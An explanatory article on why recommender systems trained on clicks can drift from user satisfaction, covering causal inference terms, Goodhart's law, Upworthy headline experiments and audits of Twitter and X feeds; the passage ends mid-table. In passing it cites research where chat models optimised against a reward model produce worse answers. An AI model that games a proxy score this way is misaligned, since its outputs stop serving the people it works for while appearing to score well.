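# Proxy targets and confounding in machine learning: why clicks are not satisfaction, and how causal methods test the difference

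## What recommenders record, and the terms of cause and effect

A recommender system selects and ranks items, such as news articles, videos, products or posts, for each user of a site or app. Engineers usually build one by training a statistical model on records of which items earlier users saw, which ones they clicked and how long they stayed. The people who run the site want users to be satisfied, for example glad to have read an article, but the records seldom show this. They train on clicks because they expect more clicks to mean more satisfied users.

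That expectation can fail in two ways, and fixing one does not fix the other. Clicks can become a poor measure of satisfaction once a system starts choosing items to get clicks. The records can also mislead about what causes a click, because the system's earlier choices determined which items each person saw.

### How a recommender works

*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) describes a typical recommender, the one in Google's app store. The store had over a million apps and often only about ten milliseconds to answer a visitor, so the system could not score every app. It first used a mix of learned models and hand-written rules to select a short list of candidates, a step called retrieval. A ranking model then gave each candidate a score, usually a probability P(y | x). Here y is an action by the visitor, such as a click or a purchase, and x is everything the model takes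 into account: the visitor's country and language, the device and the hour, the age of the app and its past statistics. The store showed the apps in order of score, logged what it had shown and what the visitor did, and trained the ranking model on the log.

Candidate retrieval often works by similarity. The system represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and keeps the items whose embeddings are close enough to the user's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that engineers tune this stage to let in some irrelevant items to avoid losing relevant ones. The ranking model can move a poor candidate down the list, but it cannot recover an item that retrieval dropped.

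Each row of the training log records an impression, which is one showing of an item to a user. The row gets the label 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and training adjusts the model until its predicted click probabilities fit those labels as closely as possible. Once the new model goes live, it determines what users see, and therefore what the next log can contain.

The same procedure works with labels other than clicks. The online shop in *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) has a "similar items" box that holds up to 16 products. Its scoring models can predict the probability of a click, an addition to the basket or an order, and the ranking of the products depends on which of these labels someone chooses.

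Large feeds combine many labels. X (2026), the social network once called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed; PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, dates the first release to 20 January. For each candidate post the model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a click and a block, and the system adds these up:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

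Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as keeping one author from filling the feed, the system shows the user the posts with the highest scores. The scores are based on fifteen actions people take on the platform and don't include users' answers about whether a post was worth reading.

A newspaper's records have the same gap. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) presents a log from the Danish daily *Ekstra Bladet* with nearly 38 million entries from 1.1 million readers. Each entry contains an anonymous reader number, the articles in view, the ones the reader clicked, the time, the seconds spent on the page and the percentage scrolled, along with details such as the device. In the sample values, the reader clicks one article, stays on it for eight seconds and scrolls through 41% of it. The article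 may have disappointed the reader, or the one fact the reader wanted may have been in the first paragraph, but the entry has no field that would distinguish the two.

### Why clicks became the target

Clicks and other behavioural traces are abundant, inexpensive and timely, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. The older method was to pay experts to judge whether each search result was relevant, which is expensive and isn't feasible for searches of a person's own files. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) explains that engineers often train recommenders on clicks because any recommender can observe them.

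Speed matters as much as cost. A click arrives within seconds of an item being shown, whereas a disappointed subscriber may take months to cancel. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that companies typically decide whether to launch a change based on experiments that last one or two weeks.

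Cunningham and colleagues found that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies and watch time. Platforms also have a business reason to do this. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the ordinary feed in such tests uses many ingredients besides predicted engagement, so the whole drop can't be attributed to engagement ranking alone.

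Satisfaction is much harder to record than behaviour because users have to be asked about it. *Query Chains*, a paper on search engines, observed that few users will spend time on explicit feedback, and Kruse and colleagues report that news sites rarely have reader ratings. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows under the video on about 0.5% of views. Users answer fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views, while it records behaviour for practically every view.

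The few users who answer surveys are not representative of the audience either. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on surveys inside TikTok's feed, found that some users answer readily and others hardly ever, and that the two groups differ in how sensitive they are to problems in a video. Kuaishou's question appears only after a viewer has watched seven seconds or half of the video, which leaves out anyone who stopped watching at once. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) reports that platforms have orders of magnitude less survey data than engagement data, too little to serve as their only guide to satisfaction.

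The *intended goal* is what the system's makers or users want, which here is a reader who is glad to have read the article. A *proxy target* is a recorded quantity that engineers use in place of that goal to train or judge the system. A proxy need not be bad. Li and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with behaviour and found that viewers engaged less than usual with videos they called unsatisfying and more than usual with videos they called satisfying. This is evidence that engagement and satisfaction are linked, but it comes from the small minority of viewers who answered and describes the link under the recommender then in use. The link may not hold once engineers train a recommender to increase engagement, because a measure loses value once people aim at it, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

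### Association and effect

A click also depends on more than the item. Users click results near the top of a list more often partly because of their position, so Joachims and colleagues call it severely biased to treat a click as "relevant" and a missing click as "irrelevant". The system chose the order, so it influenced the clicks it recorded. Describing this problem exactly requires a definition of an effect.

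The usual definition of a causal effect goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in the 1920s. Suppose a site can show a reader an article under a teaser headline (A = 1) or a plain one (A = 0). Let Y(1) be 1 if the reader would click on seeing the teaser and 0 if not, and define Y(0) the same way for the plain headline. These are the reader's *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the teaser on this reader is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the reader would click only with the teaser, −1 if the reader would click only with the plain headline, and 0 if the headline makes no difference.

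The reader sees only one headline on that visit, so the log can hold only one of the two numbers. Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a problem of missing data: every row lacks at least one potential outcome. Nobody can compute the effect for a single reader from such a log. Researchers turn instead to averages over many readers:

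- the *average effect* is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the click rate if every reader saw the teaser minus the click rate if every reader saw the plain headline;
- the *association* is E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], the click rate among readers who did see the teaser minus the rate among those who saw the plain headline.

E stands for an average, and Y without brackets is what the reader actually did. The average effect compares the same population under two conditions, whereas the association compares two different groups of people, who may have differed in how inclined they were to click before they saw any headline.

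A causal graph makes that possibility visible. It has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may be a direct cause of the second, in the convention that *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) sets out. Three nodes are enough here:

- reader type → headline
- reader type → click
- headline → click

Reader type, say habitual or occasional, influences both which headline the site shows and how likely the reader is to click on anything. That makes it a *confounder*, a common cause of an action and its outcome that makes their association differ from the action's effect. The headline and the click would be associated through reader type even if headlines had no effect on clicks. An analyst can use the graph to work out whether an effect could be recovered from the available data. The graph does not itself display potential outcomes, as *Methods in causal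 inference. Part 1* points out.

A *mediator* lies between a cause and its outcome. If the outcome is a satisfied read, the click is a mediator, because the headline affects whether the reader clicks, and a reader who does not click reads nothing. Analysts have to tell mediators from confounders because comparing cases with the same value of a confounder removes a distortion, while holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect they want to measure. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* separates the total effect of a treatment from its direct effect, which can be defined as the effect that remains when an analyst sets the mediator to a constant. A headline may also affect satisfaction directly, because it raises an expectation that the article may or may not meet.

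The arrow from reader type to headline exists because of the site's own rule for choosing headlines. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of showing each item to each user, and Li and colleagues write it in the standard way as π(x | u), the probability of item x given user u. The *logging policy* is the one that was running while the site recorded its data. The probability with which it showed a given item to a given user is that item's *propensity*. (Joachims and colleagues use the word for something slightly different, the chance that a user's judgement of a search result comes to light at all.)

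Propensities matter for reweighting old records, but sites do not always publish them. The widely used MIND log covers a million readers of Microsoft's MSN News over six weeks in 2019 and lists the articles each reader saw and which ones they clicked. *Do you MIND?* (2023) notes that the paper introducing the log does not explain how the site chose which articles to show, so outsiders who want the logging policy have to estimate it.

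An *A/B test* avoids the difficulty by assigning users at random to two versions of a system and comparing outcomes. Random assignment does not depend on reading habits, so it removes the arrow from reader type to headline. With enough users, the association in the test comes close to the average effect. Large sites have built such tests into their systems. At LinkedIn, according to *Dionysius* (2017), the service looks up a user's experimental group on each request before fetching the model that will score the candidates. However, most training data do not come from experiments on what users see. Yu and colleagues describe recommender data as generally observational, meaning that the ordinary choices of the system and its users determined what was recorded.

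### A news site's log

An invented example illustrates these terms in the rest of the discussion. A news site can run an article under a teaser, which leaves out the main fact ("The one thing missing from the council's budget"), or under a plain headline, which states it ("Council budget drops the new swimming pool"). The site shows the article once to each of 2,000 readers, of whom 1,000 visit habitually and 1,000 occasionally. The logging policy shows the teaser to each habitual reader with probability 0.9 and to each occasional reader with probability 0.1.

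After every click, the site asks whether the article was worth reading, and every reader answers. Few real sites have such complete feedback. A *satisfied read* is a click followed by a yes.

| Readers | Headline | Times shown | Clicks | Satisfied reads |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Habitual | Teaser | 900 | 360 | 144 |
| Habitual | Plain | 100 | 30 | 24 |
| Occasional | Teaser | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| Occasional | Plain | 900 | 135 | 108 |

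The editors want to use this log to choose one headline for everybody, so they need to know whether the comparison is fair and whether the site is counting the right thing. Habitual readers received most of the teasers and occasional readers most of the plain headlines, so differences between the readers may partly explain any difference between the two headlines' totals. A model trained in the usual way would also use the column of clicks, while the editors care about the column beside it.

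## Why choosing by clicks moves away from satisfaction

Among the habitual readers in the example log, the teaser had a higher click rate than the plain headline but a lower rate of satisfied reads. Of the 900 who saw the teaser, 360 clicked (40%), and of the 100 who saw the plain headline, 30 clicked (30%). Satisfied reads made up 16% of showings for the teaser and 24% for the plain headline. An editor who picks the headline with the higher click rate therefore gives this group a third fewer satisfied reads.

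The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy: a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The slogan gives no reason why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

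- *regressional*: a high score partly reflects error, so anyone who selects high scores also selects error;
- *extremal*: selection leads to extreme cases, where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds;
- *causal*: somebody acts on the proxy, or on one of its causes, in a way that does not improve the goal;
- *adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the choice of proxy.

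### Readers click before they read

Before clicking on an article, a reader sees only its *exposure features*, which are the title and the picture. The reader can judge its *content features*, such as the quality of the reporting, only after the click. Changing the exposure features alone can therefore produce clicks.

The best public evidence of this comes from Upworthy, an American site famous in the early 2010s for its teasing headlines. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 experiments that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising few. The site showed each visitor one version at random and counted the clicks. Every version led to the same article, so the article's quality can't explain a difference in clicks.

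Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, received data from 22,743 of these experiments only after a journal had provisionally accepted their analysis plan. They dropped the tests that did not vary the headline, leaving 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, more than 205 million impressions and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary, then fitted a regression that gave each experiment its own baseline and adjusted for the headline's length, complexity and date.

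In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring in about three extra clicks per 10,000 showings. Click rates could differ much more between whole headlines. In one experiment that Robertson and colleagues give as an example, 0.92% of viewers clicked on a story under one headline and 0.21% under another.

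Upworthy randomised whole headlines, so its experiments are strong evidence that one headline drew more clicks than another for the same article. The finding about negative words is less secure because editors chose the words, and headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways that the regression did not control for.

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, analyzed the same archive differently. They compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair with the same article and image, to find which features of wording marked the winner. A negative word raised a headline's odds of winning by about 20% against a rival without one, but they found no clear effect of positive words. Such features explain only a little of the outcome. A model that used eleven of them picked the winner 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

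Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that 7,004 of the experiments, or 22%, probably did not assign headlines at random. They suspect that a web cache showed everyone one version for a while before switching to the next, in which case the time of day could have been a confounder. The research teams repeated their analyses without the suspect experiments (Matias, 2024), and the results of both headline studies hardly changed.

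The archive doesn't record satisfaction, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about what readers experienced. A negative headline may describe its article accurately. *Clickbait* is an item whose title or image attracts clicks but whose content disappoints readers, and a count of clicks can't identify it. In the invented log, 40% of clicks on the teaser end in a satisfied read, compared with 80% for the plain headline.

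An editor who rewrites a headline only to get clicks produces a causal Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing grades, which doesn't help the pupils learn. A proxy can also fail causally because it shares a cause with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chat model whose more informative answers are both longer and better, so length correlates with quality. Selecting for length, however, can yield answers that are longer but no better.

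### Selection on a noisy score

Scores can disappoint even if nobody touches a headline. Suppose each article has a value to readers, V, and the site sees only a score P, which equals the value plus an error N:

P = V + N

The error N covers everything else that affects the score, such as the picture, the time of day and luck. We assume that V and N are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0 and variances 1 and s², respectively. An average article then has value 0, and a larger s² means a noisier score.

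To find the value to expect from an article with score p, split the value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = bP + R, and choose b so that R is uncorrelated with P. This requires b = Cov(V, P) / Var(P), where

- Cov(V, P) = Cov(V, V) + Cov(V, N) = 1 + 0 = 1;
- Var(P) = Var(V) + Var(N) = 1 + s².

Because V and P are jointly normal, a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it. Its mean is 0 whatever the score, and so

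E[V | P = p] = p / (1 + s²)

With s² = 1, an article that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. With s² = 4, its expected value is only 0.8, and the other 3.2 points are error. An editor who expected a value of 4 would be disappointed in both cases. But the expected value still rises with the score, so the top-scoring article remains the best choice, and it is better on average than an article picked at random, which has an expected value of 0.

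This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which here is to divide the score by 1 + s². If all scores are equally noisy, this corrects the forecasts without changing the ranking. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others, as they are for new articles with few impressions. For example, an article with score 3 and s² = 4 has an expected value of 0.6, so it falls below an article with score 2 and s² = 1, whose expected value is 1.

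El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between score and value within the top fraction of scores. When errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero as the fraction shrinks, but extremely slowly. They also studied a case in which value has a ceiling of 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Once the required score is above the ceiling, raising it further doesn't change the expected value, because each rise cuts the number of good and bad articles by the same proportion. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, meaning that further selection neither helps nor harms.

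### Errors that make selection harmful

These results depend on how the errors are distributed. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of the selected items returns to the average of the whole pool as the required score rises without limit. This happens because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error, which carries no information about value.

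Suppose a site has 10,000 articles, half of them worth reading (value 1) and half not (value 0). Each article's score equals its value, except that automated traffic adds at least 100 points to 100 articles at random. If the site keeps every article with a score of 1 or more, it keeps the 5,000 good ones and about 50 bad ones, so 99% are worth reading. If it keeps only articles with scores of 100 or more, about half are worth reading, which is no better than choosing articles at random.

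Strict selection does worse here than lenient selection, though no worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where higher scores go with lower values within the top group, and they show that errors following a power law, a common heavy-tailed shape, can produce it. Their analysis suggests that with such errors, keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive if score and value have a correlation of 0.99. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A recommender that fills a page from a million items selects far more strictly than the top 1%.

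It's unclear how often real errors are this extreme. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a chat assistant's answers during training, and found that the distributions of scores mostly looked light-tailed. Click rates cannot be strictly heavy-tailed because they cannot exceed 100%. At Upworthy, 99% of headlines had click rates below 6%, and the highest rate was 14.89%. Raw counts of views or shares have no such limit, so the problem may be more serious for sites that rank by counts.

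Errors can also depend on value. Suppose that writers with little to report work hardest on their headlines, so that the error falls as value rises. Take normal distributions again, with s² = 4 and a covariance of −1.5 between value and error:

- Cov(V, P) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5;
- Var(P) = 1 + 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 2;
- E[V | P = p] = (−0.5 / 2) × p = −0.25p.

| Score | Expected value, independent error, s² = 1 | Expected value, independent error, s² = 4 | Expected value, s² = 4, covariance −1.5 |
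|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

With the negative covariance, a site that selects high scores gets worse articles, on average, than it would by choosing at random. The slope is negative when the covariance is below −1, which means that each extra unit of value comes with a loss of more than one unit of headline appeal.

Subtler kinds of dependence between error and value can also cancel the benefit of selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of value but affects only items of middling value. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling items with large errors, so the items chosen by strong selection are, on average, no better than items chosen at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that does not assume independence.

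Some experimental evidence suggests that dependence between error and value matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that pushing a chat model further towards a high score from a small reward model eventually made its answers worse. Independent, light-tailed errors should not have that effect. The tails Kwa and colleagues measured looked light, so they think dependence is the likely explanation, though they acknowledge others.

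A site could look for these problems by asking readers to rate a random sample of articles. In the example with negative covariance, the correlation between score and value is about −0.35, and a few hundred ratings would be enough to detect it. The automated traffic is much easier to miss. A random sample of 50 articles has a 60% chance of containing no articles with inflated scores, and score and value would then match perfectly. To find the fault, the editors would also have to check the articles with the highest scores.

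Failures that appear only among the highest scores resemble the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Data from calm days would not reveal the fault. Headlines could have a similar limit. In a site's past log, headlines that leave out one detail may tend to accompany good stories, but a headline that leaves out everything may be unlike anything in the log. The negative-covariance case is different because the score was a bad guide from the start and no relation collapses under selection. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, it is not a Goodhart effect unless the covariance became negative because writers responded to the ranking.

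### Readers with conflicting wants

The calculations so far assumed that each article has a single value to the reader. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. People in their model have an impulsive side, which responds to whatever is appealing at the moment, and a reflective side, which weighs what they get against other uses of their time. The platform tries to maximise users' welfare as the reflective side judges it, but it observes only their engagement.

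A much simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A reader visits a site for one article that is worth 5 to her. The site's other articles are worth nothing to her, and each article she reads takes time worth 1. After each article, the next title tempts her to continue with probability m, so she reads 1/(1 − m) articles on average.

| Probability of temptation (m) | Articles per visit | Net value to the reader |
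|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −5 |

Increasing m from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles her reading but removes two thirds of the benefit. At 0.9, a visit leaves her worse off than not visiting. If her reflective side decides whether to visit, she stops coming and her engagement drops to zero. In their full model, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also find long sessions that bring users little benefit, and changes that steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit.

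More engagement can also be a good sign in the model. If the site had four articles worth 5 each, the reader would read all four and get a net value of 16. With one good article and three tempting ones, she also reads four but gets a net value of 1, so the site can't distinguish the two visits by counting articles read. If the site increases m to get more reading, it produces another causal Goodhart effect, because it acts on a cause of clicks that is unrelated to value.

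Later models apply the same distinction. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender can exploit temptation by steering people towards options with high engagement and low satisfaction. Uğurel and Yabe study outings, such as a trip to a restaurant across town, where people spend time and money before they find out whether the outing was worth it. Under one of their rules, the system recommends an outing only if its benefit is sufficiently likely to exceed its cost. They test the rule on simulated travellers, for whom they can compute both potential outcomes.

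People may also limit their clicks to keep recommendations from changing their opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who gets an immediate reward from each click but wants to stay close to their original opinion, and each click pulls that user's opinion towards the recommended item. Suppose opinions range from −1 to 1, and a user who starts at −1 sees only recommendations at 1. After each click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.4 on the original opinion, 0.2 on the latest one and 0.4 on the recommendation. A user who always clicks drifts to 0, while one who clicks less and less and eventually stops returns to −1.

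In this model, users may not click on items they would have enjoyed, so a site that interprets fewer clicks as less interest would be mistaken. The model is theoretical. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh specify the clicking rules rather than estimating them from behaviour, although they cite surveys in which users report using such strategies.

### Writers and publishers adapt

The effects described so far could occur with a fixed set of articles, but writers and publishers also notice what a ranking promotes and change what they produce. Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, holds that the more an indicator guides decisions, the more reason people have to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such responses as the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Their example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people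 began to breed them. People can respond this way without being hostile, as long as the metric rewards something other than the goal.

The history of online headlines fits this description. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts an early success at Upworthy, whose founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to one that teased the story of his two mothers, and the video drew 17 million views. Upworthy and other publishers then widely adopted "curiosity gap" headlines, which reveal just enough to make readers want the rest, until Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer of them. Gligorić and colleagues report that Facebook announced one such change in November 2016. No experiment separates the influence of the ranking from imitation here, but the order of events is what adaptation would produce.

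Readers may also adapt. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines drew fewer clicks than its earlier ones and suggest that the style worked best while it was new, though a change in the audience could also explain the decline. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* suggests that sharing creates a similar incentive, since journalists have a reason to write more negative articles if those articles spread further.

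When writers adapt to a ranking by clicks, they change the pool of articles a site can select from. Suppose a site has 100 articles, 20 of them with teasers, and the example log's figures for habitual readers apply to them all. An article shown at random leads to a satisfied read 22.4% of the time. If the writers of another 60 articles switch to teasers because of the ranking, the rate falls to 17.6%, even for readers who ignore the ranking. Editors can rewrite those headlines later, but they can't recover the reporting that writers skipped while they worked on them.

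Ratings from before the switch would not show this. An A/B test of the new ranking could miss it too, because both groups of readers choose from the work of the same writers. If the writers respond to the test, they change what both groups see, so comparing the groups does not measure the damage.

### Whether clicks reveal preferences

The main defence of clicks as a target is the economists' principle of *revealed preference*, that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want. Clicking takes some of a reader's time, whereas a *stated preference*, which is what people say they want when asked, requires no sacrifice and may flatter the person who gives it. Editors who overrule clicks also risk substituting their own taste for their readers'.

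The link between engagement and satisfaction at Kuaishou supports this view, and so does a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, cited by Uğurel and Yabe. In the experiment, personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more benefit than a uniform list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. But economists usually calculate this kind of benefit from choices, so the result will mainly persuade people who already accept that choices are a good measure of benefit.

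The defence only partly answers the problem of headlines. A click shows which headline a reader preferred, given what they expected from the article. It shows which article they preferred only to the extent that they could predict the content. Regular readers can do this better than occasional ones because they have learned which writers' articles deliver what the headlines promise.

Noise is a separate problem. Even if every click were a sound choice, an article could still score highest because of error. More data reduces the random part of that error, but not the effect of a misleading headline, which attracts clicks every time it appears.

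The sharpest disagreement is over conflicting wants. A reader who opens ten articles at night may delete the app the next morning. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan assume that only the reflective side counts, and a defender of clicks can fairly object that impulses are preferences too. Anyone who relies on revealed preference must still decide which of the two choices to believe, and can't do so from clicks alone. A defender could turn to slower behaviour, such as renewed subscriptions, but would then be giving up clicks as the target.

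As writers adapt, they also change what readers can choose from. Once most articles have teasers, most clicks will go to teasers, and the log will seem to show that readers prefer them. The log doesn't record what the same readers would have chosen from the earlier pool.

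## Measured gaps between the proxy and the goal

In 2012, YouTube stopped designing its search results and video suggestions around clicks. In a post headed "Why We Focus on Watch Time", YouTube explained that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if viewers soon left. The new design favoured videos that people kept watching.

Watch time penalises a misleading thumbnail only if viewers leave quickly. Beaupré, a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land, described a viewer who instead keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," he said. Watch time also favours longer videos, since one that takes ten minutes to answer a question can collect more of it than one that takes a minute. YouTube has since added surveys to identify valuable time, and its "valued watchtime" measure counts only videos that viewers rate four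 or five stars out of five.

Facebook made a similar change in August 2014. Its *News Feed FYI* (2014) reported that in an initial survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article before they clicked. Headlines that withheld this information still got a lot of clicks, so the feed showed them to more people. Facebook therefore began to consider how long people stayed away after clicking a link, taking a long absence as a sign that they had found something valuable and a quick return as a sign that they had not.

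A publisher could fail this test by writing clearly. Digiday predicted at the time that Facebook might punish sites that deliver news efficiently. In the invented example, the headline "Council budget drops the new swimming pool" contains most of the story, so a reader who clicks may need only twenty seconds for the rest. Readers who click the teaser have to search the article for the one missing fact, so they may stay longer and leave less satisfied.

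Facebook made two later feed changes that also relied on time, one in 2015 and one in early 2016, and then acted against clickbait again that August (Fortune, 2016). More recently, X's owner described new models that predict how long users will view a post and which posts they will read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. X has not disclosed how much weight it will give these models. IBTimes UK adds that a heated argument may hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation does.

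### Twitter's feed compared with a chronological one

Announcements like these acknowledge a gap but give little idea of its size. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on Twitter in February 2023, before the company became X. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

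The researchers recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order and reported which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about each side. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

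The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects the user's own choice of accounts. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any feed, so only the anger beyond that baseline can be attributed to the ranking. Since each person judged both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

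| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
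| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the scores followed bell curves, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than a random tweet from the other feed about 63% of the time. It would be the more wanted one 52% of the time, but only 45% among political tweets. The last two figures are rough because the question about wanting a tweet had only three possible answers (yes, indifferent and no).

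Over all tweets, the engagement-based ranking did slightly better than showing the latest ones, so engagement had some value as a proxy. But the gain was small for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement for each user, and for political tweets the ranking did worse than chronological order.

Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, so one or two could be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Their significant results remained significant after a correction for this. They also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions and politics, with similar results, so the findings about content don't depend only on readers' impressions. Readers reported that the engagement feed left them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test for algorithms that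 bring users back.

The researchers then asked what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' answers to the final question. They pooled each user's tweets, about twenty in all, and kept the ten the user most wanted, breaking ties at random. This feed scores well on stated preference by construction, so the other outcomes are the informative ones. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less hostility between the political sides.

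Most of the political improvement came from showing users fewer tweets from the other side. Users saw less hostility towards their own side, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. Their feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement feed. A platform that adopted this ranking might therefore please its users while showing them less disagreement. Milli and colleagues softened this side effect by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which reduced hostility sharply without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

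The re-ranking was exploratory, and its pool was small. Twitter had chosen about half of the tweets for their predicted engagement, so the pool may have held few of the civil tweets from political opponents that users might have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Twitter's ranking had already influenced the chronological feed used as the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that a feed has shown them. If writers adapted their tweets to the ranking, the change would appear in both feeds, so the comparison would not measure it.

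### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) started from what people care about in general, rather than asking about particular tweets as the audit did. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They compared the participants' own values with those expressed in posts, using a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. They labelled the posts with a language model they had trained on human judgements.

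They then estimated which values affected whether a post from a followed account reached the "For You" feed. Expressing rule conformity, societal security or tradition made a post more likely to appear, while expressing caring or dependability made it less likely. As in the Twitter audit, the comparison takes the user's choice of accounts as given.

The main result is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings of the same values match, 0 when they have no overall relation and −1 when one reverses the other. The order of a participant's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with how much the feed amplified each value. So people tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but X's ranking then slightly favored the values that mattered less to them.

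The researchers looked for an explanation in what participants did during the 24 hours after the feeds were collected.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values amplified by the feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
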